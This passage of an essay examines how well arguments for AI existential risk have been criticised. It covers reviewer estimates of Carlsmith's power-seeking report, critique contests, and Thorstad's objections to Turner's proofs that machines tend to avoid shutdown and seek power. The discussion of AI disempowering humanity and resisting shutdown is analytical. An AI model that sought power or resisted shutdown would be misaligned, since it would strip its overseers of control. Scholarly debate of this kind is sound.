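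The search may also have failed because the problem is too hard. Suppose rivals are equally likely to be few or many, and the theory has a 60% chance of being right if they are few and a 10% chance if they are many, or 35% overall. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. If it is manageable, a search fails 90% of the time when rivals are few and 20% of the time when they are many. If it is very hard, a search fails 95% of the time when rivals are few and 90% of the time when they are many. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is right from 35% to 41%, and the probability that the problem is very hard from 50% to 63%. If everyone already knew that the problem was very hard, a failed search would raise the probability that the theory is right only to 36%.

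Dawid and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They suggested that scientists could better estimate how many rivals a theory has by looking at their field's past successes. If similar theories in the field keep passing tests, they probably had few alternatives. Particle physicists, for example, had long thought there was no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it. But Dawid and colleagues noted that philosophical theories have no such record of tests, so nobody can measure how much a failed search for rivals supports one.

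Other philosophers disputed the result. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the argument cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without data about the things they describe. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, identified the assumption that the number of rival theories is unrelated to the problem's complexity, and proved a more general version of the theorem. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only for someone who starts with implausibly chosen probabilities for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replied that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field.

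That reply does not help arguments about the long-run future, because they don't belong to a field with a record of successful predictions. The theorem does show that an argument can gain support without data. But people who defend the value lock-in view by pointing out that nobody has refuted it, or described a more believable future, need to show that enough people tried and that they would probably have succeeded if the view were wrong.

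### Garfinkel looks again at the classic arguments

In 2018, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) to effective altruists, many of whom already thought AI deserved their money or careers. He accepted that AI might change the world as much as farming or industry had, but questioned what that implied for people choosing what to work on. A technology can be very important without giving anyone much influence over its long-term effects. Someone in 1780 who foresaw the importance of steam engines might have had no idea how to make the twentieth century go better.

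He returned to the subject in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about the classic arguments associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought they relied too much on a sudden jump in ability and treated a machine's goals as something engineers would add separately, when in practice training shapes goals and abilities together. If progress is gradual, people will probably see smaller failures first and learn from them. Even so, 80,000 Hours (2020) reported that he supported the continued growth of AI safety research and considered work on AI among the best ways to have a positive impact.

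Garfinkel's remarks on the history of the debate may matter more than any one objection. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, he recalled that new criticisms, such as Paul Christiano's 2018 case against a sudden takeoff, had shifted opinion among people worried about AI. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written Christiano's case in the mid-2000s. He felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what.

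If he is right, a persuasive objection was available for more than ten years before most believers took it seriously. Such a delay would be very unlikely with twenty independent critics, each with a 30% chance of finding the objection. But Robin Hanson did raise it in 2008, when he argued that growth from AI would probably be widely shared instead of coming from one small project. So the community seems to have failed Longino's last condition, that it should respond to criticism, as much as it lacked critics.

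Garfinkel belonged to the community he was criticising, so he knew the arguments in detail, as few outsiders did, but he was also more likely to share their assumptions. The LessWrong post about his 2018 talk includes the line "We have no good critics." Its author knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously committed to doing so.

### Twelve reviews of one report

Open Philanthropy then began to commission criticism, asking a range of people to review the 2021 report in which its employee Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their comments and probability estimates. They included Garfinkel, Thorstad, Nate Soares, the philosophers David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress.

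Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for a review by superforecasters, and 21 of them took part. The table shows some of their answers. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Reviewer | Such AI is feasible by 2070 | Safe versions are much harder to build | Nearly all of humanity loses power | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
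| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, median | 80% | 58% | 5% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |

Soares used a different breakdown and reached an estimate above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. Moving from Thorstad's estimate to Soares's would take a Bayes factor of about 17 million, more than MacAskill asked for to raise the hinge of history claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10. The median of the twelve published reviews was just under 3%, quite close to Carlsmith's figure, but a reader can learn little from that when informed people differ this much.

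Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on whether such AI would be feasible. They disagreed about whether safe versions would be much harder to build, and about whether a disaster would grow until people had lost control for good. Rapid progress in AI since 2021 could therefore make both of them certain that such AI is feasible and leave their disagreement almost as large.

Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, also criticised the form of the argument. Multiplying six probabilities gives a low answer unless people are willing to use very high ones, and people may forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones. Lifland thought it might be more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to reach a good future, and then estimate how likely all of that is. The superforecasters' numbers give the criticism some support. Their median probabilities for the six premises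 multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the risk was 1%. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

The superforecasters' lower figure hardly changed Carlsmith's estimate, which by then was above 10%. He said that their written arguments had not persuaded him, that he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and that he already knew many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also conceded that he would have raised his estimate if theirs had been higher, so to be consistent he had to lower it at least a little, and he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

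These reviews answered part of MacAskill's complaint, because people with very different views examined one argument premise by premise. But Open Philanthropy chose and funded the exercise, and several of the reviewers already worked in or near the same community. Soares was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garfinkel was at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Thorstad's post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

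### Half a million dollars for a factor of 3

Other funders tried to attract critics with prizes. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and run by a team that included MacAskill, published an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI. It put the risk at 15% if AI as capable as people arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it to 3% or 75%.

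Going from 15% to 35% takes a Bayes factor of about 3, the same as the barely significant trial MacAskill uses as an example of weak evidence. Falling to 7% takes a factor of about 2.3 in the other direction. The fund was offering half a million dollars for an argument no stronger than that trial, which suggests its staff expected such arguments to be rare. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest ended.

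Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. One of the two top prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who argued that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next few decades. People who expect to become very rich or die soon have less reason to save, which should push up long-term interest rates, but those rates were low. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who criticized the comparison with human evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. He argued that human abilities leapt ahead because people began to pass on knowledge to one another, which closed a gap that doesn't exist in the way engineers train AI.

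Prize money can give critics a reason to write, so a contest removes lack of payment as an explanation for their silence. But a contest also lets the funder decide which criticism is good, and critics hoping for a prize have reason to write what the judges will find reasonable. An essay that rejected the judges' whole way of thinking might be the least likely to win, even though it might be exactly the criticism they needed.

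### Thorstad and the journals

Academic journals could provide more independent criticism, but Thorstad has had trouble publishing it there. In *David Thorstad*, an interview for their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked him whether philosophers were too resistant to debates about AI and extinction. He said that editors at two journals in a row had turned down his paper on power-seeking AI. One editor wrote that the arguments he criticised were bad philosophy and futurism, and worried that publishing a refutation might make them look respectable. He said colleagues thanked him for his work but compared it to debunking conspiracy theories, which is useful but does not earn a philosopher tenure.

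Thorstad himself contributes to the lack of outside criticism. He told Pierson and Gibert that he will reply to an argument in a journal or a book, such as Chalmers's or Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion, but not to a post on an internet forum. He thinks journals hold debates to a higher standard. But many of the arguments he doubts appeared first or only on forums, where people can publish in a day. Believers can reasonably complain that nobody has answered these arguments, though it is also reasonable for academics to say they had no journal article or book to respond to.

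He also gave a more general reason to discount confident predictions about the distant future. Any forecast, he said, combines some sensitivity to the truth with random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. When a question is very hard, the sensitivity to the truth is small and the noise and bias are large. He pointed out that effective altruists' views about the most likely cause of extinction had all shifted together, by orders of magnitude. This is some evidence of a shared bias, because independent errors would not all go in the same direction, but people would also move together if they were all responding to real progress in AI.

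Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad whether the whole dispute was about priors, and he agreed. He said that within about an hour of talking, he and effective altruists usually agree that there isn't much evidence for claims such as the time of perils view. He still considers these claims crazy, they still consider them plausible, and neither side has more reasons to offer. Soares would be unlikely to agree that there is so little evidence. But if Thorstad's description of these conversations is fair, many believers and at least one prominent critic accept MacAskill's view of how strong the arguments are and have different priors.

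### What critics found in the case for power-seeking

Detailed criticism can separate claims that are often treated as one, as Thorstad (2026) does with the argument for catastrophe in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first claim is that power would help a machine achieve almost any goal. The second is that many machines would therefore seek power. The third, which the argument needs, is that they would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

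Because informal arguments had not convinced sceptics, some researchers tried to prove that machines would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known proof in 2021. It compares the futures that different actions leave open. For example, suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among 99 others. Each of the 100 states has a different value, and those values can be shuffled among the states. Shutting down is best only when the highest value lands on the shutdown state, which happens in 1% of all possible shuffles, so in that sense staying on is best for most goals.

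Thorstad replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has 9,900 states, the highest-value state is there in 99% of the shuffles, so most goals now favour going to Dreamland. Defenders could accept this, but then engineers could make machines safe by giving them somewhere harmless to go. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible machine would treat all those states like a single shutdown state because they are much the same. But then we can learn little about what a machine will do by counting states.

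This objection looks correct as far as the counting goes, and it applies to many arguments that begin "most possible goals".
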